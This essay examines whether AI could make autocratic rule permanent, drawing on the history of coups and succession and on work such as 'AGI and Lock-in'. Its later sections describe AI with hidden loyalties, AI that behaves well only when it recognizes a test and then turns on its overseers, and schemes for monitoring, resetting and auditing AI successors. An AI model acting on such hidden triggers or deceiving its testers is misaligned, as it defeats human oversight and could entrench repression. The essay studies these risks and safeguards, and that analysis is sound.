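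Svolik's account of how rulers escape their allies' control fits automation well, since a ruler could replace soldiers, police and officials in the same small steps. But few rulers complete all the steps, and established autocrats are the most likely to do so. They are already the most secure against coups, so AI might help them less than it would help an insecure junta, which might fall before it finished automating.

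### One fault in every copy

Human soldiers differ from one another, but copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses. Suppose an army has 1,000 units, and in a crisis each has a 10 percent chance of disobeying. If the units decide independently, about 100 will disobey and almost never more than 130, so the ruler keeps most of his army. If all 1,000 run on the same model, and the model has a 10 percent chance of failing in that crisis, the average number of disobedient units is still 100, but there is a 90 percent chance that every unit obeys and a 10 percent chance that none does.

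The comparison favors human soldiers a little, because they do not decide independently. As the fall of Milošević showed, each refusal makes the next one safer, so human armies can also collapse in a day. But soldiers usually refuse together when the ruler already looks weak, and he may see it coming and make concessions. A hidden fault in a model could appear when he seemed secure, or in a kind of crisis that nobody had thought to test.

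A hostile state or a domestic rival could also exploit a shared fault deliberately. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designs most of an army's systems, they might all share the same few weaknesses. This matters for permanence because even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something disables every copy of the AI and the regime falls as a result, it has an even chance of falling within about 690 years, even if nothing else can bring it down.

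A ruler could keep a saved copy of the model to replace any machine whose behaviour had drifted, but the copy would share any fault that was there from the beginning. Using different models would help, but it could also split the army. If two independent models each ran half the army and each had a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of the whole army failing would drop to 1 percent. But there would be an 18 percent chance that exactly one half failed, leaving the ruler with two armies that might fight each other. Rulers who set up a separate guard to protect themselves from the regular army take the same risk.

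### Safeguards and their limits

Davidson and his coauthors think safeguards could reduce the risk of an AI-enabled coup to very low levels if work on them starts early enough. Their proposals for governments and AI companies include building AI that refuses unlawful orders, checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, and using several suppliers.

AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers now provide. Forethought recommends that companies train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that they publish the rules their systems follow. It also suggests that no single person should command enough military AI to seize power. Orders could pass through several officers or need several people's approval, and courts could perhaps veto them. More tentatively, it proposes that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's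 own citizens, so that only human soldiers could put down a popular uprising.

The law may be least clear during a constitutional crisis, when several authorities claim to be in charge. If AI systems deferred completely to a court, the judges themselves could stage a coup. Courts do not have that power now, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the country. If the systems instead interpreted the law themselves, they might act on a loophole that nobody had noticed. Forethought has no complete answer, and recommends testing the rules and the models against as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

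To check for hidden loyalties, outside experts would examine a model, its training data and ideally the code. Forethought also recommends security rules strict enough to bind a company's own executives, since they are the people most able to tamper with a model. If a company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, the outside experts might lack the skill to find a hidden loyalty, and the company's own AI could not be trusted to check itself.

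With several suppliers, a company that had corrupted its systems would control only part of the army, and different companies' systems could monitor one another. The suppliers have to be independent at every stage, because manufacturers that all used one company's AI to design their weapons would produce weapons with that AI's faults and loyalties. Forethought therefore advises against merging AI development into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project might, however, protect its models better from theft and face less pressure to cut corners on safety.

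A leader who was already close to taking power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that some of them, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, cannot be changed without another party's consent. It adds that many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would not go to great lengths to create one.

This answer assumes that other parties are free to object. Davidson and his coauthors acknowledge that their analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more widely. In an established autocracy the ruler makes the law, so AI that obeyed the law would obey him. He would also choose the auditors. He might want several suppliers, but for his own protection. The safeguard most likely to bind him would be a foreign company that refused to sell him AI for repression, or that could withdraw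 the AI it had sold him. If he could run an openly available model on his own computers, no supplier could refuse him.

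## Succession: what happens when a ruler must be replaced

Obedient machines might protect a ruler from his soldiers and officials, but somebody would still have to take over when he died or could no longer govern. A regime can fail at that point by collapsing in a fight over who rules next, or by passing intact to a successor with different aims. Clear succession rules have made such fights much less likely, but they have done far less to keep successors faithful to a founder's aims.

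### The risks of naming an heir

A ruler who names an heir gives one person a strong reason to want him gone. The heir gains followers, because officers and ministers want to be on good terms with the next ruler. The heir may also fear that the ruler will change his mind. In 1952, the political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem. Ben Ali was a kind of crown prince when he removed Bourguiba in 1987, since Tunisia's constitution made the prime minister next in line.

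A ruler who names no successor faces a different problem, which Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call the coordination problem. Allies support a ruler because he rewards them, and an ageing ruler without an heir cannot promise that the rewards will continue. His allies expect a struggle after his death and know the winner will probably get rid of the losers. One of them may therefore stage a coup before he dies, since a successful coup gives the others a leader to unite behind.

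The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a son is the safest heir because he is young enough to wait. If everyone lives to 70 and the ruler is 50, his 30-year-old son can wait 20 years and then rule for 20, or seize power now and rule for 40. If the son has a 90 percent chance of still being the heir when his father dies, waiting gives him 18 years of rule on average. A coup gives him an average of 40 years multiplied by its chance of success, assuming he never rules if it fails. Waiting is therefore better unless that chance is above 45 percent. The ruler's 45-year-old brother would rule for 5 years if he waited and 25 if he seized power now. If he also has a 90 percent chance of inheriting, a coup is better for him once its chance of success is above 18 percent.

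Some relatives of modern autocrats have tried to seize power instead of waiting to inherit it. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) mentions Hafez al-Assad's brother Rifaat, who attempted a coup in Syria in 1983, and Teodoro Obiang, who overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Obiang's uncle was 18 years older than him, so a large age gap does not fully protect a ruler.

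### Kings and their eldest sons

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. These states used three main succession rules. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited the throne. Under election, the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic states such as Poland and Kiev, the throne went to the king's next brother before any of his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

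| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share whom domestic rivals deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The last row is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the share of monarchs deposed by the average reign. At the rate of 0.7 percent a year under primogeniture, half of all reigns would last more than 90 years if deposition were the only danger, so most of these kings died before anyone overthrew them. Part of the gap between the succession rules comes from other differences between the states. After controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell still found a 63 percent lower risk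 of deposition under primogeniture than under election.

Strong kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, in which case the rule would be a result of their security. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their rules. The risk of deposition was 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, since a state may have adopted the rule just as its kings were growing stronger. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new law only if the next succession followed it and the new king lasted at least a year. This would exclude an attempt to introduce primogeniture that ended in a coup, which makes the rule look somewhat safer than it was.

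The comparison between brothers and sons has a similar weakness. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs whose sons did. Tullock's argument predicts this, but people who overthrow a king also have good reason to keep his son off the throne, so some of the difference must exist because depositions led to brothers succeeding. The evidence on agnatic seniority as a whole is more convincing, since within the same state the risk of deposition was about 2.6 times as high under it as under election. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a king was better off with no clear heir than with one close to his own age.

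Primogeniture had a drawback, because birth does not select for ability. Elected kings and kings' brothers were more likely to be adults who could lead an army, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*. Kokkonen and Sundell found that foreign enemies were at first more likely to remove a king under primogeniture, and that the rule gave kings an advantage against foreign enemies only after 200 to 300 years. In the long run it seems to have helped states survive. Of the 19 states that used it throughout, 10 still existed in 1801, and a foreign power had conquered only one of the other nine. None of the 11 states that used only election or agnatic seniority survived, and foreign powers conquered nine of them. Poland adopted primogeniture in 1791, but its neighbours divided up the country before the new law could take effect.

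Orderly inheritance also reduced the risk of civil war. A blog post, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), quotes a study of 28 states over 800 years. The study focused on monarchs who died naturally, because those overthrown by rivals had probably already been in trouble. Successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but succession wars became much rarer as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

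These rules protected kings from rivals inside the elite, but they did not ensure that monarchy would survive. Kokkonen and Sundell leave out three removals that people outside the elite may have caused: the Glorious, French and Batavian revolutions. Every European monarchy that still existed at the start of the nineteenth century had adopted primogeniture. By the middle of the twentieth century, revolutions, lost wars and elected parliaments had ended nearly all of these monarchies or taken away their power.

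The few absolute monarchies that remain show a similar pattern. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at monarchs who came to the throne after 1900 in nine of them. None was deposed in the three countries that practise primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco), while at least one was deposed in each of the other six. But the sample contains only 44 monarchs, and the countries differ in many other ways.

### Sons, parties and constitutions since 1946

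Modern autocrats who are not monarchs seldom pass power to their sons. Brownlee studied 258 such autocrats who ruled for at least three years after the Second World War and found only 22 cases in which hereditary succession was a real possibility. He then asked whether the ruler or the ruling party had come first.

In seven of the 22 cases the ruler came before the ruling party. Five of these rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases the party came first, and only three rulers installed a son. Which came first therefore correctly predicts the outcome in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77 percent. Brownlee argues that a party that has already chosen a leader can do so again, while an elite with no such experience would rather accept the son than risk a struggle. This fits Tullock's view that hereditary succession appeals to the ruler's allies as well as to the ruler.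 However, the pattern rests on 22 cases, and Brownlee leaves out sons such as Nicu Ceaușescu and Qusay Hussein, whose fathers fell before they could hand over power.

Meng (2017), in *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, gives much more weight to written rules than to parties. She found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful handover in autocratic successions around the world from 1946 to 2015. In 47 African countries from 1960 to 2005, regimes with constitutional succession rules and a clear successor were significantly more likely to go through several changes of leader, whether or not they had a long-standing party. Wescott (2021), reviewing Meng's later book, reports that regimes with such rules and informal power-sharing also lasted longer and faced fewer coup attempts. Term limits mattered much less, because they set when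 a ruler must leave but not who replaces him.

A written succession rule works only if the armed forces follow it. When Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo died in February 2005 after 38 years in power, the constitution made the head of parliament interim president, but he was abroad and could not get back into the country. The army broke the succession rule by installing Eyadéma's son Faure, whom his father had made a minister two years earlier, and the regime survived.

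### Which comes first, the rule or the security

*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) argues that succession rules protect rulers from coups because ambitious ministers who expect their turn to come have more to gain from waiting than from plotting, which makes them harder to recruit. Other scholars describe the heir as a barrier, because anyone who seizes power has to defeat both the ruler and a second person with a strong interest in the regime. Frantz and Stein found fewer coup attempts against rulers whose regimes had succession rules. Because the risk of a coup might itself affect whether a ruler accepts such rules, they also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses only variation in the rules that comes from an outside source.

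Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that coup risk largely determines whether a ruler names a successor, rather than the other way around. A vice presidency is a valuable gift to an ally, but only a ruler who already controls the army can safely give it. Naming an heir also disappoints everyone else who hoped to be chosen, and a coup may become their only way to the top.

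Sharman used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of a successful coup in about 2,400 country-years of autocracy, covering 103 countries between 1961 and 2006. The model used 23 facts about each country, such as the ruler's age, national income and whether there was a ruling party. He then compared each country with itself over time. When a country's estimated risk rose by ten percentage points, the chance that it had a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points. That is a noticeable drop, since only a fifth of the country-years had a vice president.

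Sharman's result should make us more cautious about the claim that heirs protect rulers, but it does not refute it. Coup risk accounts for only about 1 percent of the changes over time within countries, and some of the correlation may come from coups that had already happened. In El Salvador, the officers who seized power in October 1979 suspended the vice presidency, and the model's estimated risk of another coup in 1980 was 45 percent. The office was vacant because soldiers had just overthrown the government, so this case tells us little about whether insecure rulers choose to go without an heir.

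Robert Mugabe's career in Zimbabwe fits Sharman's account better. Mugabe created a vice presidency in 1987, at the height of his power, and in 1990 added a second, which he gave to leaders of a rival party he had absorbed. Later he set possible successors against each other so that none became too strong. In 2017 he made his choice of successor clear by dismissing one of them, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to make way for his wife Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa, who replaced Mugabe within weeks.

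The European evidence is stronger than the modern evidence because it covers eight centuries and lets us compare the same states under different succession rules. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a clear rule choosing a successor much younger than the ruler makes his overthrow less likely. A weak ruler who names an ambitious colleague may well increase his risk of being overthrown.

### Successors with different aims

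In 1969 Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, and the prince swore loyalty to the principles of Franco's movement. Franco died in November 1975, and Juan Carlos became king two days later without a fight. The succession went as Franco had arranged, but his regime did not last. By the end of 1978 Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution.

Changes like this one are the main reason Caplan worries about succession, though his examples are the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. On Econlib, he calls succession "the key to longevity." He argues that a totalitarian state competing with freer countries must let its future leaders learn about those countries or fall dangerously far behind. But leaders who have seen how people live elsewhere may stop believing in the system they inherit.

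Caplan is right that a change of ruler made a great difference in both the Soviet Union and China, but his explanation, foreign influence, is less convincing. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, was behind an amnesty that released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death, and he was no admirer of Western freedom. A simpler explanation is that the men around Stalin had spent years afraid that he would kill them, and none of them wanted another ruler who could. Deng had lived in France as a young man, but he became a communist there. Mao had purged him twice, which may have influenced him more than anything he saw abroad.

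North Korea is the clearest counterexample to the claim that contact with freer countries changes an heir. Kim Jong Il succeeded his father in 1994, and Kim Jong Un succeeded him in 2011. Kim Jong Un had attended school in Switzerland, but he kept the prison camps and the family's absolute rule, and he expanded the country's nuclear arsenal. He may have kept the system because his claim to rule depends entirely on his family's record, so he would lose a great deal by rejecting it. Khrushchev, who was not related to Stalin, denounced him in 1956 and remained leader of the party.

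A successor can also be worse than the man he replaces. Lenin allowed private trade again in 1921, but his successor, Stalin, abolished it and forced the peasants into collective farms. In Caplan's two main examples, the previous ruler was so brutal that his successor could hardly have been harsher. If we also count Lenin, Stalin and the Kims, a new ruler seems to create an opportunity for change in either direction rather than reliably bring moderation.

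Each succession is a risk for anyone trying to build a permanent regime, because the new ruler may not keep the founder's aims. Suppose each new ruler has a 90 percent chance of keeping them. The chance that they survive ten successions is then only 35 percent. If each ruler reigned for about 22 years, as European kings did under primogeniture, the chance would drop below half after about 140 years. Primogeniture cannot help, since it chooses heirs by birth, whatever their beliefs. Ruling parties can watch a candidate for decades before promoting him, but the Soviet party's careful selection still produced Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms helped end its rule. This explains the interest in AI successors that would keep a founder's values exactly.

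A new ruler may not be able to change much at once. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie) argues that ageing leaders who manage their own succession leave behind a temporary check on the next ruler's power. If the old leader's appointees still hold the main offices, a successor who disagrees with the old leader has to wait until he can replace them. A few years without major change after a handover are therefore weak evidence that the old leader's aims have survived.

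### Iran in 2026

Publicly naming an heir may endanger a ruler, but it also gives him time to find out what the heir thinks. In 1985 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that selects the Supreme Leader, named Hossein Ali Montazeri to succeed the first, Ruhollah Khomeini. Montazeri objected to the mass execution of political prisoners in 1988, and Khomeini dismissed him in March 1989. Khomeini died that June, and the assembly chose Ali Khamenei within a day, although he lacked the senior religious rank that the constitution then required.

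Khamenei never publicly named an heir during his 36 years in power, so when the strikes of February 2026 killed him, Iran had a procedure for replacing him but no designated successor. The constitution gives the leader's duties to a temporary council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric until the Assembly of Experts chooses a new leader. Voters elect the assembly, but only from candidates whom the Guardian Council approves, and the Supreme Leader appoints half of the Guardian Council. Khamenei therefore had decades to influence who would choose his successor.

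The assembly took eight days, during a war, to choose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had never held elected office. The choice was awkward for a republic whose founders had overthrown a hereditary monarchy. It was also unexpected given Brownlee's results, because the assembly was older than Khamenei's rule and had already chosen a leader once. Brownlee's data do include three rulers who installed a son even though their party was older than their rule, so Iran may be another exception. The war may have made a familiar name more attractive than an open contest.

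Months later the Islamic Republic was still in power, and in that sense the succession worked. It is much less clear whether the succession settled who governs. The new leader had still not appeared in public, and a group of commanders, clerics and civilians was reportedly making the decisions. Such a group can hold together while a foreign enemy threatens all its members, then split when the threat recedes. If Mojtaba Khamenei proved unable to rule, the regime would need a second succession, and he has no known heir.

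The events of 2026 are good evidence that an autocracy with a working succession procedure can survive the sudden loss of its leader even if it has not named an heir. They are weaker evidence about a peaceful succession, in which rivals would have had less reason to unite. It is too early to say whether the regime's aims have changed.

### Russia without an heir

Vladimir Putin turned 74 in October 2026 and has not named a successor. Constitutional changes in 2020 allow him to stay in office until 2036, when he would be 83. If he died or resigned, the prime minister would become acting president, and Russia would have to hold an election within three months.

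Putin came to power this way himself. Boris Yeltsin resigned on 31 December 1999, which made Putin acting president, and Putin won the election three months later with the advantages of office. One of his first acts was a decree protecting Yeltsin from prosecution. The rule gives the prime minister a head start, and Putin has mostly picked prime ministers with little following in the army or security services. This resembles Wescott's account of rulers who choose a successor because he is too weak to depose them. When term limits required Putin to leave the presidency in 2008, he passed it to Dmitry Medvedev, governed as prime minister, and took it back four years later.

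Leaving the question open may well be sensible for Putin. An heir from his own circle would probably be close to him in age, and Kokkonen and Sundell's evidence indicates that such an heir is worse for a ruler than having no clear heir. Mugabe's fall shows what can happen when a ruler announces a choice that the army dislikes. Sharman also points to Mexico, where each president kept three or four ministers in contention and revealed his choice as late as possible, so that the losers had no time to act. The system produced eleven peaceful handovers between 1934 and 2000.

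But Mexico's presidents left on a fixed date and were alive to announce their chosen successor, and an established party was ready to unite behind him. Putin could die without warning, and his party has never had to choose a leader without him. Russia has faced this kind of uncertainty before. Peter the Great gave the tsar the right to choose his own successor, then died in 1725 without naming one. Palace guards put Elizabeth on the throne in 1741 and Catherine the Great in 1762. Kokkonen and Sundell date Russia's adoption of primogeniture to 1801, later than any other surviving state in their study.

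If Meng's findings from Africa apply to Russia, Putin's silence about a successor protects him but puts the regime at some risk, because regimes with a clear successor were more likely to survive several changes of leader. That risk may be small the first time, since most autocracies outlast a ruler who dies naturally in office. A prime minister who took over would control state television and the officials who run elections, and the rest of the elite might prefer him to a fight, as the elites Brownlee studied preferred a ruler's son. He would also be free to end or continue the war in Ukraine without having told anyone in advance which he wanted.

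## AI successors built to keep a ruler's values

A ruler can choose his successor but cannot control what that person does with power, as Franco's choice of Juan Carlos showed. An AI successor might remove this limit. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest argument that it could in *AGI and Lock-in*. They write about institutions in general, and think one could preserve goals such as democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, or doing whatever a chosen group of people would have wanted. An autocrat would presumably want the last of these, with himself as the group's only member.

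Under this plan, the founder stores his values in a mind that will outlast him and protects the stored copies from damage. He then hands all the work the regime depends on to AI systems that share those values, and sets up checks to catch any that drift from them.

### Storing values in a mind

A will or a constitution preserves only what its writer thought to put down. Finnveden and his coauthors note that nobody can work out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about moral problems that new technologies have raised, because they left too little detail about their views. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be an emulation, which is a computer copy of the ruler's brain, or a newly designed AI that had discussed with him at length how his principles apply to awkward cases.

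In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate his personality closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a good reason to doubt that emulations of a ruler would work together. People's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Stalin had colleagues killed because he suspected them of plotting against him, and a Politburo made up of his copies probably would plot against one another. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest that engineers might modify emulations to care more about a shared goal, but they expect newly designed AI to arrive first and to give its makers more control. Such an AI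 could pursue the ruler's aims for the country without wanting to be in charge itself.

Training an AI on a ruler's record might also distort his views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three fairly small language models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied each group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 percent. On the questions the training covered, the models leaned further toward the majority side than the training answers did. If a ruler had backed his generals against his ministers in 70 percent of disputes, an AI trained on those decisions might back the generals in 85 percent. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering, so a careful builder could probably avoid most of it.

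### Protecting the copies from errors

Storing the AI unchanged is the easiest part of the plan. Computer memory occasionally changes a 0 to a 1 by accident, but an operator who keeps several copies can compare them and restore the version found in most of them.

Suppose each copy has a chance p of being wrong at the time of the comparison, and errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two copies can be wrong, and the second covers the case where all three are. If p is 10 percent, the total is 2.7 percent plus 0.1 percent, or 2.8 percent. For any odd number n of copies, the chance is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k copies out of n.

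The table gives the chance that most copies are wrong.

| Copies | Each has a 10% chance of error | Each has a 1% chance of error | 10% chance each, plus a 1% chance of a flaw in every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | about 1 in 80 million | 1.1% |

When copies make errors independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, adding a few copies can greatly reduce the chance that a majority vote is wrong. If each copy had a 40 percent chance of error, the majority of nine copies would still be wrong 27 percent of the time. If each copy's chance of error were above 50 percent, adding copies would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

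Regular repair matters as much as the number of copies. If three copies each have a 1 percent chance of going wrong in any year and nobody repairs them, the chance that most are wrong after a century is about 70 percent. If someone compares and repairs them every year, the chance that most are ever wrong at once during the century is about 3 percent. With nine copies and yearly repair, that chance is a little over 1 percent in a million years.

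In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory and assumed daily repair. With one copy, each bit would have a 0.4 percent chance of surviving. With three copies, the petabyte would still contain about a million errors, but with five there would be a 99.99 percent chance of no errors. He would keep five such sets in different places, in case of earthquakes or careless deletion, for a total of 25 times the original data. That much storage is practical if the regime uses it only for a few crucial files, such as the stored minds.

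This calculation assumes that people or machines supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for the whole billion years. Error correction can therefore protect a ruler's values from accidents, but it cannot save a regime failing for other reasons.

### Flaws that every copy shares

The last column of the table shows the risk when errors are not independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the original contained a flaw, no number of copies can bring the risk below 1 percent. An army that runs on a single AI model has the same weakness. Finnveden and his coauthors accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once. Keeping copies around the world would protect the data from a meteor, but would not fix a flaw in the original.

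Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a harder case in the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which a civilization is committed to creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in how all the civilization's AIs reason, and the new design produces something else. A vote among the AIs would not help, because the argument would convince them all. In an autocracy, the AIs might similarly be convinced by a clever but mistaken argument that the founder would have wanted to share command of his police with an ally.

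Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AIs review it. He said a regime could also be "unreasonably conservative", giving nearly all its AIs narrow jobs and letting none of them do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked flawed reasoning. He also pointed out that using new technology safely often means answering philosophical questions.

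Shared flaws could also spread without anyone noticing. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite leanings answer sets of 5,000 questions on school mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, none of which asked for an opinion. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison they reported, the smaller models picked up some of the leaning of the model whose answers they were trained on. A regime that used its first AI to train the inspectors of later ones might pass the first AI's faults to the inspectors.

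### Applying old values to new cases

A perfect record of a ruler's values does not settle how to apply them. Suppose a ruler decreed that no foreign soldier may ever enter the capital. Two centuries later, a foreign company offers robots to guard the city's buildings, and the company's home government could take control of them in a war. Error correction can preserve the exact wording of the rule, but it cannot determine whether the robots count as soldiers.

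Finnveden and his coauthors describe how a regime could start up the stored mind afresh, explain the situation to it and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to being able to "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution. But a mind stored for two centuries would need to learn a lot before it could answer, and its answer might depend on what it learned and in what order. Whoever briefed it would hold some of the founder's power, as courtiers do when they control what an isolated king hears.

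The remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to start many copies of the AI, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. If their rulings depend on the order, the process has introduced something that did not come from the founder. Another warning sign is a ruling that contradicts his clear instructions. A copy that knows less about the case could also be given a summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and judge whether that copy broke a rule the founder never wanted broken. This test is hard to run fairly, because almost any good decision can sound terrible if the summary leaves out key facts.

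Some disagreements might never go away. Finnveden and his coauthors say that a cautious regime could then choose an option that is clearly not disastrous, even if it is not the best, and keep its AIs away from the question in future. A deeper difficulty is that the founder's own view of the robots might have depended on which argument he heard first. In that case there is no fact about what he would have wanted, so even a perfect copy of his mind could not preserve his answer.

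### Handing over the work and checking it

The stored mind can only judge, so other AI systems have to carry out its rulings as soldiers, officials and engineers. These systems must be aligned with the founder's values, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. Finnveden and his coauthors argue that a regime needs only a relatively easy version of alignment. Its AI need not be smarter than people. Building it safely can be slow and expensive, as long as the regime can stop anyone else from using better AI. A single country among rivals could not do that.

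The AI's values need not match the founder's exactly, because he has to hand over power only once. If the AI never changed afterwards, a single handover with a 70 percent chance of preserving his aims would do slightly better than four successive human rulers with a 90 percent chance each, who would preserve them about 66 percent of the time.

The regime could keep the AI from changing by regularly resetting it to a state that had passed thorough tests. But resetting erases whatever an AI has learned since, and some jobs need long experience. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AIs with simple jobs often and supervising those that need experience. For example, an AI engineer might spend months on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each new design. Several similar systems could also do the same task and vote, which would catch random drift.

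The regime would also keep testing its AIs in simulated crises. An AI that recognized a test could behave well just for the test. Finnveden and his coauthors reply that testers as able as the AI would notice the same clues and could remove them. They admit this fails when an AI can recognize something the testers cannot produce. For example, finding the factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, but checking them is easy. An AI could behave perfectly until someone showed it those factors, then turn against the regime.

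They would put an AI under supervision whenever it met something very unfamiliar. They also hope for tools that would let engineers read its goals from its internal computations. They are unsure how readable advanced AI will be, but think it more likely than not that a regime willing to make large sacrifices for readability could eventually get it.

In "AGI and Lock-in", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call their argument about storing values solid but are less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid new dilemmas by giving up growth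 and new technology. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they still think stability is more likely than not to be possible for a trillion years, and they regard the arguments as fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20 percent.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky describes an even more controlled version, in which digital people live in virtual environments that reset if any important feature changes. He thinks stability for billions of years is a serious possibility but is "far from confident".

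### Whether learning would change the values

People's values are mixed up with their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experiences can change them. The values of an AI successor that kept learning might change in the same way. Jim Buhler, commenting on *AGI and Lock-in*, pointed out that if an AI's goals were cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, its values would persist by default and the regime would not need elaborate checks. Finnveden agreed that storing a "values-file" with error correction would then be enough, but he had mostly been imagining the harder case, where no such file exists. Today's language models appear to be that harder case, because training shapes their values and knowledge through the same set of numbers, called weights.

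Research on language models shows that how well their values survive further training depends on the training method. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, sets its values early. Preference optimization, which usually comes later and trains the model on comparisons between better and worse answers, changed those values very little.

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training could undo a model's existing political leaning. They made eleven versions of one model, ranging from one that sided almost always with Republicans to one that sided almost always with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples brought every version back to neutral. A common form of preference optimization left them close to their original leanings. In some longer sequences of training, no mixture of examples could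 bring the most extreme versions back to neutral.

A ruler could take some comfort from this, since an engineer who chose the right method might update an AI heir without changing its values much. But anyone else with access to the weights could use supervised fine-tuning to replace those values. An inspector also could not tell from a model's current answers how easily further training would change them. When the same researchers trained models further on the opposing group's answers, models that had leaned the same way throughout their earlier training switched 20 to 28 percent of their answers. Some models whose leaning had changed during that training switched more than 80 percent.

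A regime could also keep the AI's weights fixed by not training it further. The AI would then have to learn about later events from documents. That might work for a few years, but an AI meant to govern for centuries would eventually need either retraining or a very large set of documents to bring it up to date.

### What tests of long use can show

*Drift No More?* (2025) studied how far a model's responses move away from a user's original instructions during a long conversation. In its experiments this drift levelled off, instead of continuing to grow as is usually assumed, and reminders of the goal lowered the level. The result is mildly encouraging for a ruler who wants to build a lasting AI successor, though even a stable amount of drift may be too much in a regime's police force.

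In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents in a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to maximize profit, but also gave it messages and news meant to push it toward companies with low emissions. Every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal, several that had kept to the goal on their own continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Human successors can behave similarly, governing according to their own judgment while leaving their predecessor's arrangements in place.

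This gives some support to resetting AI systems, since the models did well when they started with a clean history. It also shows a danger in handing work from one AI to the next, because the successor can pick up its predecessor's drift from the record of what the predecessor did.

These tests provide little evidence about drift over centuries. Each simulated step was a quarter of a year, and Menon and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, so a model that never drifted had completed 300 quarters, or 75 simulated years, across the ten runs. When no failure occurs in n independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Here that is 1 percent a quarter, which would give an even chance of failure within about 17 years.

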